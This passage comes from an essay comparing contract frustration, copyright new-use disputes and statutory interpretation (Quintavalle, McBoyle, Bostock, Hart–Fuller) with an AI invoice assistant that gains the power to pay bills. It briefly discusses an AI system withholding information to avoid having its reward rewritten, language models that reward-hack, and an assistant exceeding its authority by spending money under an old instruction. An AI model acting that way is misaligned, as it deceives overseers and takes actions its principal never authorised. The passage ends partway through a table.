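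So a general provision for change can cover a change nobody predicted. If the invoice assistant's owner had written "use whatever tools you have, now or later", she would have much less reason to complain about the first payment.

### Ending, adapting or renegotiating

In English law, frustration ends a contract automatically, but only for the future. Henry did not have to pay the remaining £50, but he abandoned his claim to recover the £25 deposit. Under an Act of 1943, he could now generally recover it, less any allowance for the other side's expenses. An AI agent that followed this model would stop work on the whole instruction as soon as its basis changed. Invoices would go unanswered, and the owner would learn of the change when she discovered them.

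It can also be hard to say when the basis changed. Lord Reid accepted that frustration might result from gradual change, but he could find no moment at which Davis Contractors could have declared the contract over. Software may likewise get slightly better at reading contracts every month until it can negotiate them. Lord Reid also saw a difficulty in letting a party finish the work without raising the question and then claim that the contract had ended along the way. An assistant deserves the same suspicion if it makes payments for six months without raising the question and then claims that its old limits lapsed in March.

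German law is less drastic. Section 313 of the Civil Code applies when the circumstances on which a contract was based have seriously changed and the parties would not have made the same contract had they foreseen the change. A party can then demand that the contract be adapted if, taking into account who bore the risk, it would be unreasonable to hold that party to the original terms. The contract can be ended only if adaptation is impossible or unreasonable.

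Adaptation resembles a purposive reading in that it keeps the arrangement alive and changes the terms to fit, but a party who demands new terms under section 313 needs the other side's agreement or a court's decision. An agent that reinterprets its own instruction and acts on the result has neither. It is also answering the hypothetical question that Lord Radcliffe thought unanswerable, and no one is there to check its answer.

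Since 2016, article 1195 of the French Civil Code has allowed a party to ask for renegotiation if an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively expensive and that party had not accepted the risk. The party must keep performing during the talks. If the talks fail, the two sides can agree either to end the contract or to ask a judge to adapt it. If they can't agree within a reasonable time, either side can ask the judge to revise or end it.

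Of the three models, this one fits the invoice assistant best, and it is close to the conservative reading. If the owner never replies to the assistant's proposal, the old routine continues. A French company losing money on every delivery can't wait indefinitely, so the article provides for a judge.

### When performance gets easier

All these rules deal with events that make a promise impossible, ruinous or pointless, whereas a new ability usually makes a promise easier to keep. A builder who used a new machine to finish 78 houses in two months would have no grounds to claim frustration and no reason to try.

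A new capability may change the job that the instruction describes, from writing emails to spending money. The idea of a radically different performance can therefore apply to instructions as well as contracts, and so can the search for a foundation that both sides took for granted. A court that read the owner's words as the Court of Appeal read Henry's promise would say that they were general enough to cover payments, but that she did not have payments in mind when she used them.

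The distinction between a change in kind and a change in degree is less reliable for software. House-building remained the same job despite the extra months and cost. The purchasing program was also still doing its old job when it began ordering 40 boxes of paper in a morning, but its owner would want to know about the change.

A new ability can make an old task look pointless, which is closer to the coronation cases. Suppose the owner also asked her assistant to send her a list of unpaid bills every Friday so that she could pay them at the weekend. Once the assistant pays the bills itself, it might conclude that the list has lost its purpose, but the list is now the only way she can see what is about to leave her account. The list still has value, as the fleet at Spithead did after the naval review was cancelled, so the assistant should ask before dropping it.

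An assistant shouldn't apply the English test as strictly as courts do. Courts rarely release people from contracts, because someone else has relied on the promise, as Canary Wharf's owners did when they put up a building. If the assistant asks whether "deal with" includes payments, nobody loses a bargain, and its owner can change her instruction freely. The threshold for asking can therefore be much lower than the threshold for frustration.

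But the threshold for departing from the instruction should stay high. Lord Radcliffe feared that if disappointed expectations were enough, an "untold range" of obligations would become uncertain. An owner who tells her assistant never to share supplier prices needs that rule to hold next year, even if the assistant has by then become good enough at negotiating to see some advantage in sharing them.

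### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Economists use a broader term for these problems, incomplete contracting. A complete contract would specify what each party must do, and what it receives, in every possible state of the world, but real contracts don't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably don't want it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

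They argue that a reward function is incomplete in the same way, citing the boat that circled in a lagoon as one example. They conclude that flawed rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so researchers should plan for them rather than treat each one as an engineering mistake.

They then match the reasons why people leave contracts incomplete with reasons why designers misspecify rewards:

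- People can't think of everything that might happen, and neither can designers.
- Working out and drafting more terms costs more than it seems to be worth, as does more engineering.
- A court can't verify some facts, such as how hard someone tried. Similarly, nobody yet knows how to build some of the things a designer would like to reward into a learning system.
- The parties expect to know more later, so they plan to renegotiate or to let a court fill the gap. Designers plan to revise the reward.
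- A party may keep quiet about a gap because raising it would reveal something valuable.

Most of these reasons are innocent, and several apply to the owner's instruction, but deliberately withholding information is more worrying. A software company that plans to add payments next year, and expects to earn commission on them, has a reason not to suggest that customers write a rule about payments now. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider an advanced AI system that expects a human to rewrite its reward and withholds information to keep the one it has. French-style renegotiation depends on the agent honestly reporting what has changed, so it wouldn't work with such a system.

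Some of the economics concerns who decides what to do when a contract doesn't cover a situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a model that distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the practical ability to get one's choice carried out. The owner keeps formal authority over invoices after the upgrade, but if the assistant reads every bill and she reads none, it makes most of the decisions.

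Another result is that rewarding only the easily measured parts of a job can draw effort away from the rest. Paying teachers by test scores encourages them to teach to the test, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, an assistant with a bank login should perhaps be rewarded less for clearing invoices quickly than it was when it could only draft, because speed now competes with checking whether the company owes the money.

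### The vase

People manage with incomplete contracts because they don't rely on the written terms alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns rewards for moving boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its reward function concerns vases. A human worker who is paid by the box walks around the vase. She knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel guilty. Law and custom in effect add an implied term about vases to her contract.

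A fixed rule against breaking things would not be an adequate substitute. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients believe the vase is sacred and that breaking it will make them worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict what the people around them would condemn and weigh that condemnation against an action, rather than systems programmed with one community's values. They think AI systems lack both abilities.

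That was a fair description of the robots of 2018. Today's language models are good at predicting what people would object to, such as breaking a vase, but the experiments on reward hacking showed that they are less reliable at acting on those predictions. Their ability to predict objections has improved much more than their tendency to take them into account.

The argument also has a limit when an agent gains new abilities, because people need time to develop a custom before it can fill a gap. Although the vase was new to the robot, the rule about other people's property was long established. When the first AI assistant received a bank login, nobody had a settled view of how much it could spend without asking, so even a perfect reader of social norms would have found little guidance. It could have borrowed from the norms for human bookkeepers, but those norms were developed for people who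 don't work at three in the morning or pay 400 bills in a minute.

Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, including Hadfield, extend the idea to language models in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025). They define a contract as an action and a reward function that scores the model's output for a given prompt. Developers usually learn that function from people's choices between pairs of answers, so it reflects only the situations those people saw. For instance, a model may learn that long answers score well and become wordy without becoming more helpful.

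Stanczak and colleagues look to social norms, economics and contract law to fill the gaps, and suggest continual learning as one way to keep up when norms change. They also go further than the 2018 paper by treating incompleteness partly as an opportunity. If no developer can settle every question in advance, the people a system affects can help decide the open ones as they arise. For the invoice assistant, that would mean giving the owner an easy way to set and revise its powers, which is more practical than trying to write a perfect first instruction. Stanczak and colleagues deliberately leave out technical details, so their proposal remains an untested direction for research.

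Their account also treats a user's prompt as a proposed contract, which the model implicitly accepts or rejects. This stretches the analogy, and Desai and Riedl's objection that a program can't consent applies here too. But the argument about incompleteness doesn't require consent, because a reward function or an instruction has gaps whether or not anyone agreed to it.

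## Copyright licences older than the technology they are applied to

In 1939 Disney paid Igor Stravinsky $6,000 for a licence to use *The Rite of Spring* in a film. Disney put the music in *Fantasia*, and in 1991 it began selling the film on videocassette and laser disc. By 1998 those sales had brought in more than $360 million. Boosey & Hawkes, which had owned the copyright since 1947, argued that a licence for a motion picture did not cover a cassette.

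A copyright licence is a permission to use someone else's work in certain ways, and American lawyers call disputes like this one "new-use" problems. In the coronation cases, the parties disputed whether frustration had ended the contract. Here both sides accept that the old permission still stands, but they disagree about what it covers. The same question arises with the invoice assistant, but the assistant works for the owner, who can withdraw her instruction at any time. Disney owed Stravinsky no loyalty and held a right that he had agreed was irrevocable.

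### Films in the living room

In January 1930 Hans Bartsch acquired the film rights to a German musical play, known in America as *Maytime*, from its authors. He passed them on to Warner Brothers that May. MGM acquired them in 1935, made a successful film, and from 1958 licensed it for television. Bartsch had meanwhile bought the authors' remaining rights, and his widow claimed that these included the television rights.

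The trial judge ruled for MGM, holding that the 1930 grant covered television because it included reproduction by cinematography "or any process analogous thereto". On appeal in *Bartsch v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Inc* (1968), Judge Friendly also ruled for MGM but doubted that reason. Broadcasting pictures to millions of homes seemed to him nothing like cinematography, and the same reading would have allowed a live broadcast of the play, which even MGM did not claim. He relied instead on the right to "copyright, vend, license and exhibit" the film throughout the world, reading "exhibit" to cover showing it by any method, including television.

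Friendly didn't pretend that anyone had meant this in 1930. Bartsch was dead, the Warner Brothers lawyer remembered nothing about the negotiation, and the language had very likely never had a decisive meaning on the point. So he chose between two general rules set out by Melville Nimmer, a copyright scholar:

- **The narrow rule:** a licence covers only the clear core meaning of its words. "Motion picture rights" means showing a film in cinemas, and any doubtful use stays with the grantor.
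- **The broad rule:** the licence holder may pursue any use that can reasonably be said to fall within the medium that the licence describes.

Friendly preferred the broad rule, which is the literal reading limited by the word "reasonably". The narrow rule is close to the conservative reading, but it leaves the right with the grantor when a question is unanswered, instead of prompting the licence holder to ask.

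It mattered to Friendly that knowledgeable people in the film business already saw television's possibilities in 1930, and that Bartsch was an experienced businessman. He distinguished an earlier New York case about a medium that was completely unknown when the parties signed, where the court had not expected the grantor to reserve rights in something he could not have known about. He also distinguished a case in which a prizefighter had granted film rights in 1935. That court, applying Pennsylvania law, held that the grant did not cover television, largely because the boxer was unsophisticated. When it comes to software, the owner of a small company is probably more like the boxer than like Bartsch.

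Twenty years later another appeals court took the narrower view. In 1969 Herbert Cohen had licensed a song called "Merry-Go-Round" for the film *Medium Cool*, and the licence allowed the film to be shown in theatres and "by means of television". Paramount, which later took over the licence, sold about 2,725 videocassettes of the film for $69,024. In *Cohen v. Paramount Pictures Corp* (1988), Judge Hug held that the licence did not permit these sales. Cassettes can be played on a television set, but the court reasoned that television also requires a station or cable company to choose what is on, and that a viewer with only a set could not replay a programme once it was over.

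His main reason was that home video recorders were unknown in 1969, as both sides agreed, so Cohen must have assumed that theatres and networks would control who saw the film and when. This is a capability assumption about the audience. Viewers could not keep a copy of the film, which limited what Cohen was giving away, much as having to press send herself limited what the owner was delegating, and neither had any reason to write the limit down.

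Cohen's licence also allowed the studio to record his song "in any manner, medium, form or language". Hug pointed out that permission to record and copy a song is not permission to sell the copies.

Stravinsky's licence contained nearly the same phrase, yet Judge Leval, in *Boosey & Hawkes Music Publishers, Ltd. v. The Walt Disney Company* (1998), held that its basic terms did cover video. The outcomes differed partly because of the licences' wording. Cohen's listed the channels through which the public could see the film, while Stravinsky's limited the music to one motion picture, in time with the images. *Fantasia* on a cassette is still that motion picture. The outcomes also differed because Leval rejected Hug's reasoning.

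Disney's victory was incomplete because the licence depended on performance in theatres licensed by ASCAP, a society that collects fees for composers, and Leval found that clause too unclear to interpret without a trial. The dispute concerned only sales abroad, because *The Rite of Spring* was in the public domain in the United States.

### Is there a way to avoid choosing a default?

Leval wrote that courts should use "neutral principles of contract interpretation", and denied that he was applying any default rule. In his view, a party that wants to depart from the most reasonable reading of the words should have negotiated for wording to that effect. The parties' intentions are little help when they were not thinking about the new use. Past dealings and industry custom can't help much either, because nobody had dealt in that use before.

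This is a strong argument against guessing at intentions, but it doesn't remove the default. Whether "motion picture" more reasonably includes a cassette depends on how generally one describes a motion picture. A cassette holds a motion picture if the term means a series of moving images, but not if it means what people went to a cinema to see in 1939. The contract doesn't settle which description to use, and choosing the general one leads to the broad rule. Friendly was more candid in presenting his decision as a choice between two approaches.

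That choice can decide a case, as the e-book disputes show. Between 1961 and 1982 William Styron, Kurt Vonnegut and Robert B. Parker signed contracts that gave Random House, or a publisher it later absorbed, the right to "print, publish and sell the work in book form". In 2000 and early 2001 they licensed e-books of eight works to a new company, Rosetta Books. Rosetta began selling them on 26 February 2001, and Random House sued the next day.

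Random House's rights were exclusive, so a broad reading of its contracts would have let it stop the authors from dealing with anyone else. According to RosettaBooks' *Legal Archive* (2002), Random House claimed electronic rights to its whole backlist of nearly 21,000 titles, whether or not the contracts mentioned those rights.

In *Random House, Inc. v. Rosetta Books LLC* (2001), Judge Stein refused to halt the ebook sales while the case went on. Random House argued that "book form" meant the author's complete text as a reading experience. But the contracts had separate clauses for book-club editions, reprints and Braille, which would have been pointless if "book form" already covered every kind of book. The authors had also crossed out parts of the publisher's standard form, and people in publishing understood the phrase to grant only limited rights.

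Some of the contracts did provide for future technology, covering "Xerox and other forms of copying", including forms "hereafter developed". Stein read this as covering only future photocopiers. A phrase about future technology applies only to the thing it modifies. An instruction to deal with invoices using any future tools might cover paying them, but not hiring a bookkeeper.

Stein distinguished the film cases on four grounds. Their licences used broader words, a film on television or cassette is still in the same medium, the film companies had made something new out of the licensed work, and in 2001 start-ups were at least as likely as established publishers to develop new technology. The second ground is the weakest, because a judge can nearly always find enough differences or similarities to decide either way whether something is a new medium. Stein stressed that e-books need software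 and a device, and that readers can search them, change the font and look up words. But a videocassette needs a machine too. It also lets the viewer skip the dull parts, which was one of Hug's reasons for thinking it fundamentally different from television.

The appeal settled little. Publishers Weekly's *Court Denies RH Appeal Against Rosetta* (2002) reports that the appeals court saw "some appeal" in the argument that an e-book is simply a form of book, but let Stein's ruling stand. Law Journal Newsletters' *Random House Suit Brings Renewed Push for E-Book Rights in Older Contracts* (2012) adds that the court expressly reserved its view of the merits, and that the parties settled soon afterwards. Authors did not always win later cases. In the Southern District of New York's *Harpercollins Publishers LLC v. Open Road Integrated Media, LLP*, the publisher prevailed, under a 1971 contract,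 over a rival's e-book of the children's novel *Julie of the Wolves*.

RosettaBooks also argued that Random House had added electronic rights to its standard contracts in 1994 because it knew that the old ones did not include them. Bartsch's widow had made a similar argument, showing that in 1930 Warner Brothers often asked other grantors for television rights by name. Friendly was not persuaded, since the company might have thought general words were safer than raising the subject, or might just have copied an existing form. An AI agent can give such evidence more weight than he did. If the owner's instructions to a second, newer assistant allow it to pay bills up to £200, the first assistant has some reason to think that "deal with" never included paying them, and it can ask the owner.

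### Drafting, windfalls and incentives

Friendly put the burden of drafting on the grantor. If Bartsch or the authors had wanted to limit the film to cinemas, he wrote, they could have said so. Leval thought that holding both sides to the contract's wording would encourage them to anticipate and bargain over future uses.

Some grantors tried to protect themselves. Bartsch had reserved all other rights, including any that "may hereafter come into existence", and Stravinsky had reserved everything he had not specifically granted. Friendly and Leval dismissed both clauses as truisms, because they kept only what the rest of the contract had not given away. But Hug read a similar clause as excluding uses unknown at the time. Broad wording could also help the licensee. Hug described a licence for songs in *American Graffiti* that allowed the studio to show the film "by any means or methods now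 or hereafter known", which another court had found broad enough to cover videocassettes.

Either side could have settled the matter in about ten words, but only if it knew which words to use. That favours putting the burden on whoever writes such documents regularly. In Hollywood that was usually the studio. For the invoice assistant, it is the software company, which can write one good question about payments for thousands of customers, while each customer writes a single sentence and has never heard of a reservation clause.

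Whichever rule a court adopts, someone gets a gain that nobody bargained for. Hug objected that the original licensee could not have paid for video rights in 1969, and that the licence holder should not now "reap the entire windfall". Leval conceded that shutting authors out of unforeseen profits was not a happy result, but thought it fairer than taking away rights that a company could reasonably find in its contract. *Fantasia*'s video revenue was 60,000 times Stravinsky's fee, but that ratio exaggerates Disney's gain, because the film also used music by Bach, Beethoven and others, and Disney paid for the animation. Under the narrow rule, a composer whose piece can't easily be cut from a finished film could instead demand far more than the music is worth.

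Both rules also affect whether anyone uses the new technology. Leval feared that film producers would avoid new formats if using them meant losing the right to show their older films. Friendly worried about deadlock. MGM owned the film, so if Bartsch's widow owned the television rights, neither could broadcast *Maytime* alone.

Limited evidence suggests that deadlock was rare, even under contracts that left plenty of room for argument. The Los Angeles Times' *Video Rights Ruling a Thorn for Hollywood*, published in the week of the Cohen decision, reported that about 20,000 films were available on cassette, while rights disputes or refusals to sign had kept dozens off the market, including *Bringing Up Baby* and *Annie Get Your Gun*. The count leaves out the time and money spent on negotiations that succeeded. Deadlock is an even weaker reason for a broad reading when the grantor is alive,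 can be reached by email and employs the agent.

### Germany's third option

German law used to be stricter than either American rule. Under the Copyright Act of 1965, a grant of rights for types of use still unknown had no legal effect, so even the *American Graffiti* wording would have failed. Matthias Rudolph traces this provision to the case law of the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest court before the war, which wanted authors to share in revenue from new uses of their work. The rule protected authors from signing away rights whose value they could not judge. But whenever a new medium appeared, a publisher with thousands of old contracts needed a new agreement with every author or the author's heirs.

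In 2008 Germany replaced it with a procedure. In the official translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, which reflects the Act as it stood in 2021, section 31a allows grants for unknown uses on these terms:

1. The author makes the grant in writing.
2. When the licence holder intends to begin a new type of use, it sends a notice to the author's last known address.
3. The author may revoke the grant for that use until three months after the licence holder sent the notice.
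4. Under section 32c, the licence holder must tell the author without delay once the new use begins, and pay separate, equitable remuneration for it.

An author can't waive in advance the right to revoke the grant or the right to be paid. Otherwise, a publisher could restore the broad rule by adding a waiver to its standard form. Vague wording doesn't help the publisher much either. If a grant doesn't name the types of use, section 31(5) limits it to the purpose both parties had in mind.

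Authors lose the right to revoke if they agree on payment for the new use after it becomes known, or if a collective agreement on pay covers that use. The right also ends when the author dies. If a new use makes sense only for a combined work, such as an encyclopedia, one contributor can't block it in bad faith. Someone who offers a work free to everybody doesn't need a written contract. Computer programs are exempt from the rule on separate pay.

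The largest exception is for films. An author who lets someone film a work is presumed to allow every type of use of the film, and cannot revoke that permission for new types. *Maytime*'s writers therefore could not have vetoed television under the new German rule, though section 32c would have entitled them to payment. Germany seems to have addressed Friendly's worry about deadlock where it is most acute, in works with many contributors, and to have dealt with the windfall by requiring payment.

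Section 137l treats older contracts differently. If an author granted a publisher all the essential rights between 1966 and the end of 2007, exclusively and without limits of time or place, the grant also covers uses that were unknown at the time, unless the author objects. For a use first known after 2007, the author has three months from the publisher's notice to object. For uses already known on 1 January 2008, the author had only one year, and the section doesn't require the publisher to send any notice, so an author who didn't follow legislation could lose a right without hearing about it. The transfer did not apply to rights that the author had already granted to someone else, so a German publisher in Rosetta's position would have kept its deals.

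### Giving the owner notice

Under this procedure, before the invoice assistant made its first payment, it or the software company would tell the owner that the assistant can now pay suppliers from her account, propose limits, and give her a date by which to object. If she said nothing, the assistant would start paying on that date. Because advance waivers are banned, it could not treat "don't bother me" as a waiver of this notice.

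Three months is a reasonable wait for a novel, but it is too long for a bill due in 30 days. If the assistant made 50 payments a month, each saving £8 of the owner's time as in the earlier example, waiting three months would cost up to £1,200, while waiting a week would cost about £90. The German text also doesn't expressly forbid a publisher from starting before the three months are up. The assistant should have to wait, because an owner who revokes permission can stop future payments but may not get back money already sent.

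The separate payment has no obvious equivalent, since the owner already benefits when the assistant saves her time. But if the software company earns commissions from the suppliers it pays, the windfall problem returns, and perhaps the company should share those commissions with her.

The main weakness is that silence counts as consent. If the owner never reads the notice, the assistant is in effect acting without asking. On the earlier figures, that is better than drafting emails only if the chance that she would object is below about 2%. This threshold doesn't depend on how often she reads her notices, because the rule about silence doesn't affect the ones she reads and answers.

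If she could reverse an unwanted payment for £8 in total, the threshold would rise to 50%. So the German procedure would suit powers whose effects are easy to undo, such as sorting bills into folders or scheduling payments that she can still cancel. The assistant should wait for her explicit approval before signing contracts or sending money abroad.

If an update adds 20 features, one message that lists the two or three serious powers first would serve the owner better than 20 notices, each with its own deadline.

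The German rule that the right to revoke ends when the author dies is a poor model for an assistant. It makes sense for a book, because a publisher has invested in it and the author's heirs may be hard to find. If the owner dies or falls seriously ill during the notice period, nobody is left to object, so the assistant should not use the new power until someone with authority over the company's account replies.

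No notice goes out unless someone recognises that the use is new. Disney saw a cassette of *Fantasia* as the same film, and Random House saw an e-book as another kind of book. An assistant that sees a bank transfer as another way of dealing with an invoice will likewise send no notice. The software company should therefore start the notice process itself, and wait until the notice period ends before connecting the assistant to the bank.

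## Statutes applied to things their drafters never imagined

In 1990 the British Parliament made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Six years later scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by cell nuclear replacement. They took an unfertilised egg, replaced its nucleus with one from an adult sheep's cell, and used an electric pulse to start it developing. If someone did the same with a human egg, would the Act apply?

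The ProLife Alliance, which opposed embryo research, argued that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. A win would have left human cloning unregulated and put Parliament under pressure to pass a new law. In *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* (2001), Mr Justice Crane agreed, holding that an embryo under the Act had to come from fertilisation, which a cloned one did not. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and in 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, also held that the Act covered cloned embryos.

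A statute is more like the owner's instruction to her invoice assistant than a copyright licence is, because Parliament gives an order for a reason and leaves other people to carry it out for years. The licence between Disney and Stravinsky was a bargain, so any reading of it favoured one of them at the other's expense.

### Why Parliament mentioned fertilisation

Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, described the court's task as giving effect to Parliament's purpose "within the permissible bounds of interpretation" (reprinted in E-Law Resources' *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle*). He thought strict literalism would force drafters to provide for every possible event and could also defeat Parliament's will, because judges who focused on details of wording might lose sight of the Act's purpose.

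He then considered why the definition included the words "where fertilisation is complete". The words would exclude cloned embryos if Parliament had been choosing between embryos created with and without fertilisation. In his view, Parliament cannot have been making that choice, because it did not know that embryos could be created without fertilisation. He concluded that the words mark when a fertilised egg starts to count as an embryo.

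For much the same reason, Alice's reward function was no evidence about lava. But even if the Act's words did not exclude cloned embryos, that didn't show that Parliament wanted to regulate them, so Lord Bingham still had to find that intention in the Act's purpose.

He denied that he was changing the meaning of any words. He wrote that an Act about dogs can never apply to cats, but it can apply to an animal that nobody regarded as a dog when Parliament passed the Act. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003), Lord Steyn similarly treated Acts as generally "always speaking", meaning that courts apply them to present-day conditions unless Parliament was dealing only with a particular problem of its time.

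The argument depends on a claim about what Parliament knew, which opponents of the ruling say is false. The Progress Educational Trust comment piece *Shoddy judgement from law lords* points out that scientists had already cloned some mammals by 1990, and that the official Warnock Report of 1984 had discussed making embryos by nuclear replacement. On that account, Parliament knew about nuclear replacement and deliberately made fertilisation part of the definition.

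The Act gives this objection some support. It prohibited licences for replacing the nucleus of a cell taken from an embryo, so Parliament had evidently thought about one form of cloning. Perhaps it had not imagined that cloning from an adult's cell would work, which surprised many biologists when Dolly was born. An AI agent can make the same kind of mistake about what its principal had considered. Before the invoice assistant concludes that its owner never considered payments, it should check whether she has ever mentioned them.

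### Lord Wilberforce's test

Lord Bingham turned to Lord Wilberforce's speech in *Royal College of Nursing v DHSS* (1981) for a method of dealing with new facts. The Abortion Act 1967 protected an abortion only when a "registered medical practitioner" terminated the pregnancy. In 1967, terminating a pregnancy meant a doctor performing surgery. Hospitals later began using a drug that induced labour over many hours, and nurses did much of the work on a doctor's instructions. The Lords had to decide whether it was still the doctor who terminated the pregnancy.

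Wilberforce started from the state of affairs that Parliament knew about when it passed the Act. A court may apply the Act to new facts if they belong to the same genus, or general kind, as the old ones. It may also do so if the Act has a clear purpose that the court can fulfil only by extending it. He then set limits:

- Courts should be less willing to extend an Act that Parliament meant to be restrictive, or one with strict wording.
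- They should be much less willing if the new subject differs "in kind or dimension" from the old one.
- They cannot fill a gap by asking what Parliament would have done if it had known the facts.

*Quintavalle, cloning and the Purposive Approach* (Howells, 2010) summarises the case for law students, who tend to learn the test as the standard English statement of the purposive reading. But Wilberforce set it out in a dissent. He thought that Parliament had approved operations by doctors and that the new procedure went beyond this, while three of the five Lords thought it was enough for a doctor to prescribe the treatment and remain in charge of it. Counting the lower courts, five of the nine judges who heard the case believed that the nurses were acting unlawfully. A test that leaves experts so divided is a weak constraint on an agent already inclined towards a particular answer.

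Lord Bingham found cloning an easier case. An embryo made by cell nuclear replacement was very similar, as an organism, to one made by fertilisation. The main difference was that it could grow into a copy of the person who supplied the nucleus, which he considered a reason for more control. It was harder to say whether the Act was restrictive, because it permitted research while limiting the freedom researchers had before. He decided that loyalty to the Act's purpose required regulating anything not significantly different from what it already regulated.

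He also accepted that he could not ask what Parliament would have done. Instead he asked whether Parliament could rationally have left cloned embryos unregulated if it had known about them, and answered that it could not.

That is uncomfortably close to the question he had just ruled out, but asking what Parliament would have done means choosing among many possible laws, including a complete ban. Lord Radcliffe thought nobody could make that kind of guess about a contract. Lord Bingham's question only excludes an outcome that no sensible author could have wanted. It is much easier to answer, so it would be useful for the invoice assistant too. The owner could obviously have rationally wanted her assistant to draft emails but not spend money, so the assistant has no basis for extending "deal with" to payments. Moving money also differs in kind from writing, and the assistant can still fulfil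 the purpose of the instruction by drafting.

The test works differently for an instruction never to email supplier prices to anyone outside the company. If the assistant later gains access to a messaging app, sending the prices through it would disclose them in the same way, and the owner could hardly have wanted to forbid one and allow the other. Here the purposive reading extends a safeguard, as it did in *Quintavalle*, where the literal reading would have let anyone clone a human embryo without a licence.

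The ProLife Alliance also argued that if the Act did cover cloned embryos, the clause about replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell should ban them. The Lords disagreed because the new technique replaces the nucleus of an egg. They had read the definition of an embryo generously but read the prohibition literally. A purposive judge could have decided otherwise, since the clause suggests that Parliament disliked the form of cloning it knew about. The decision allowed the licensing authority to both control and permit cloning research. Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* describes legislators' and scientists' relief at the decision.

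In *Quintavalle v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2005), the Lords went further and held that the authority could license tests to find an embryo whose tissue would match that of a sick brother or sister. The Act had no specific provision for this, but Parliament had created a specialist body to make such decisions and given it broad powers. American judges have been more suspicious of officials who claim large new powers under generally worded statutes.

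### A stolen aeroplane and a dismissed employee

William McBoyle had a stolen aeroplane flown from Illinois to Oklahoma. A federal law of 1919 made it a crime to move a stolen "motor vehicle" between states, and defined the term to include cars, lorries, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. Justice Holmes thought the law's words made people picture vehicles moving on land. He refused to extend it to aircraft merely because a similar policy might apply to them, or because Congress would probably have used broader words if it had thought of aircraft.

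An aeroplane propels itself and doesn't run on rails, so a strict literalist could have sent McBoyle to prison. *McBoyle* is therefore not a simple example of the literal reading, though lawyers often contrast it with purposive decisions. Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024), in *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, cite the case for the principle that a general word at the end of a list covers only things like the items before it. Researchers have tried to adapt this canon, among others, for AI systems.

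Aeroplanes were also well known in 1919, so Holmes was not dealing with an unforeseen invention. He was worried about fair warning. People need to know from ordinary language what will send them to prison, and they can't know this in advance if it depends on a judge's guess at what Congress would have added.

*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) is a clearer example of following the words. Gerald Bostock lost his job with a county in Georgia after he joined a gay softball league. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of sex. Hardly anyone in 1964 expected it to protect gay employees, but Justice Gorsuch, writing for six of the nine justices, held that it did. He reasoned that if an employer dismisses a man for being attracted to men but keeps a woman who is also attracted to men, the man's sex is part of the reason for his dismissal. Gorsuch wrote that "the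 limits of the drafters' imagination" were no reason to ignore clear words.

Justice Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that courts should follow ordinary meaning rather than literal meaning. He said that people distinguish discrimination against women or men from discrimination against gay people in everyday speech. Both he and Gorsuch considered themselves faithful to the text.

*Bostock* helps explain when a literal reading is attractive, even though no one in the case had gained a new ability: employers could dismiss gay staff in 1964 as easily as in 2020. Congress had published a rule that protected employees against their employers, and Bostock was entitled to rely on it whether or not its drafters had him in mind. No one else relies on the owner's instruction to her assistant in this way. If the assistant reads it literally and spends her money, it harms the person who wrote the instruction.

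### A truck on a pedestal

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued over this problem in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. Hart's example was a rule banning vehicles from a park. He accepted that judges have to consider aims and consequences in doubtful cases such as roller skates. But he thought the words settle the central cases, and that nobody needs a theory about the rule's purpose to know that it excludes an ordinary car.

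Fuller replied with an example in which local patriots want to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet most people would hesitate to say that the memorial breaks the rule. According to Fuller, an ordinary car looks like an easy case only because we already have some idea of what the rule is for.

He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man, sitting upright at three in the morning and waiting for a delayed train, has nodded off. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the first is asleep, but the law is presumably aimed at people like the second.

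Hart and Fuller therefore disagreed about when a reader has to think about purpose. If the words can settle a case by themselves, Mr Justice Crane could stop once he saw that nobody had fertilised the egg. If they can't, Lord Bingham was right to ask why Parliament had mentioned fertilisation. (Hart might well have put a cloned embryo among the doubtful cases.)

Hart's approach becomes risky when an AI agent gains a new ability. "Deal with supplier invoices" was clear when the assistant could only draft emails, and paying an invoice still looks like a central example of dealing with it. An agent that considers purpose only when the words seem doubtful might never ask whether the instruction was meant to authorize payment. It would do better to treat the new ability itself as a reason to doubt what the instruction covers.

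Ordinary readers seem to consider both a rule's text and its purpose when judging whether someone has broken it. In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) found that text had the stronger influence overall. Moral purposes affected people's judgments when the conditions favoured a spontaneous answer, while people kept closer to the text when the conditions encouraged analysis. They suggest that part of the philosophical dispute reflects two ways of reasoning, whose influence varies even within the same person.

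In earlier surveys by Tobia, most laypeople, law students and judges agreed that a bicycle is a vehicle, but most laypeople did not think that "no vehicles in the park" prohibits bicycles. A program that applied a dictionary definition of "vehicle" would therefore get the rule wrong by most people's standards.

### Old powers and sweeping new uses

American courts have developed something like the conservative reading for government agencies. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly authorised it. General words are not enough, even if they could cover the power as a matter of definition. The disputes have often concerned an old law that officials put to a new use:

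| What Congress had authorised | What officials tried to do |
|---|---|
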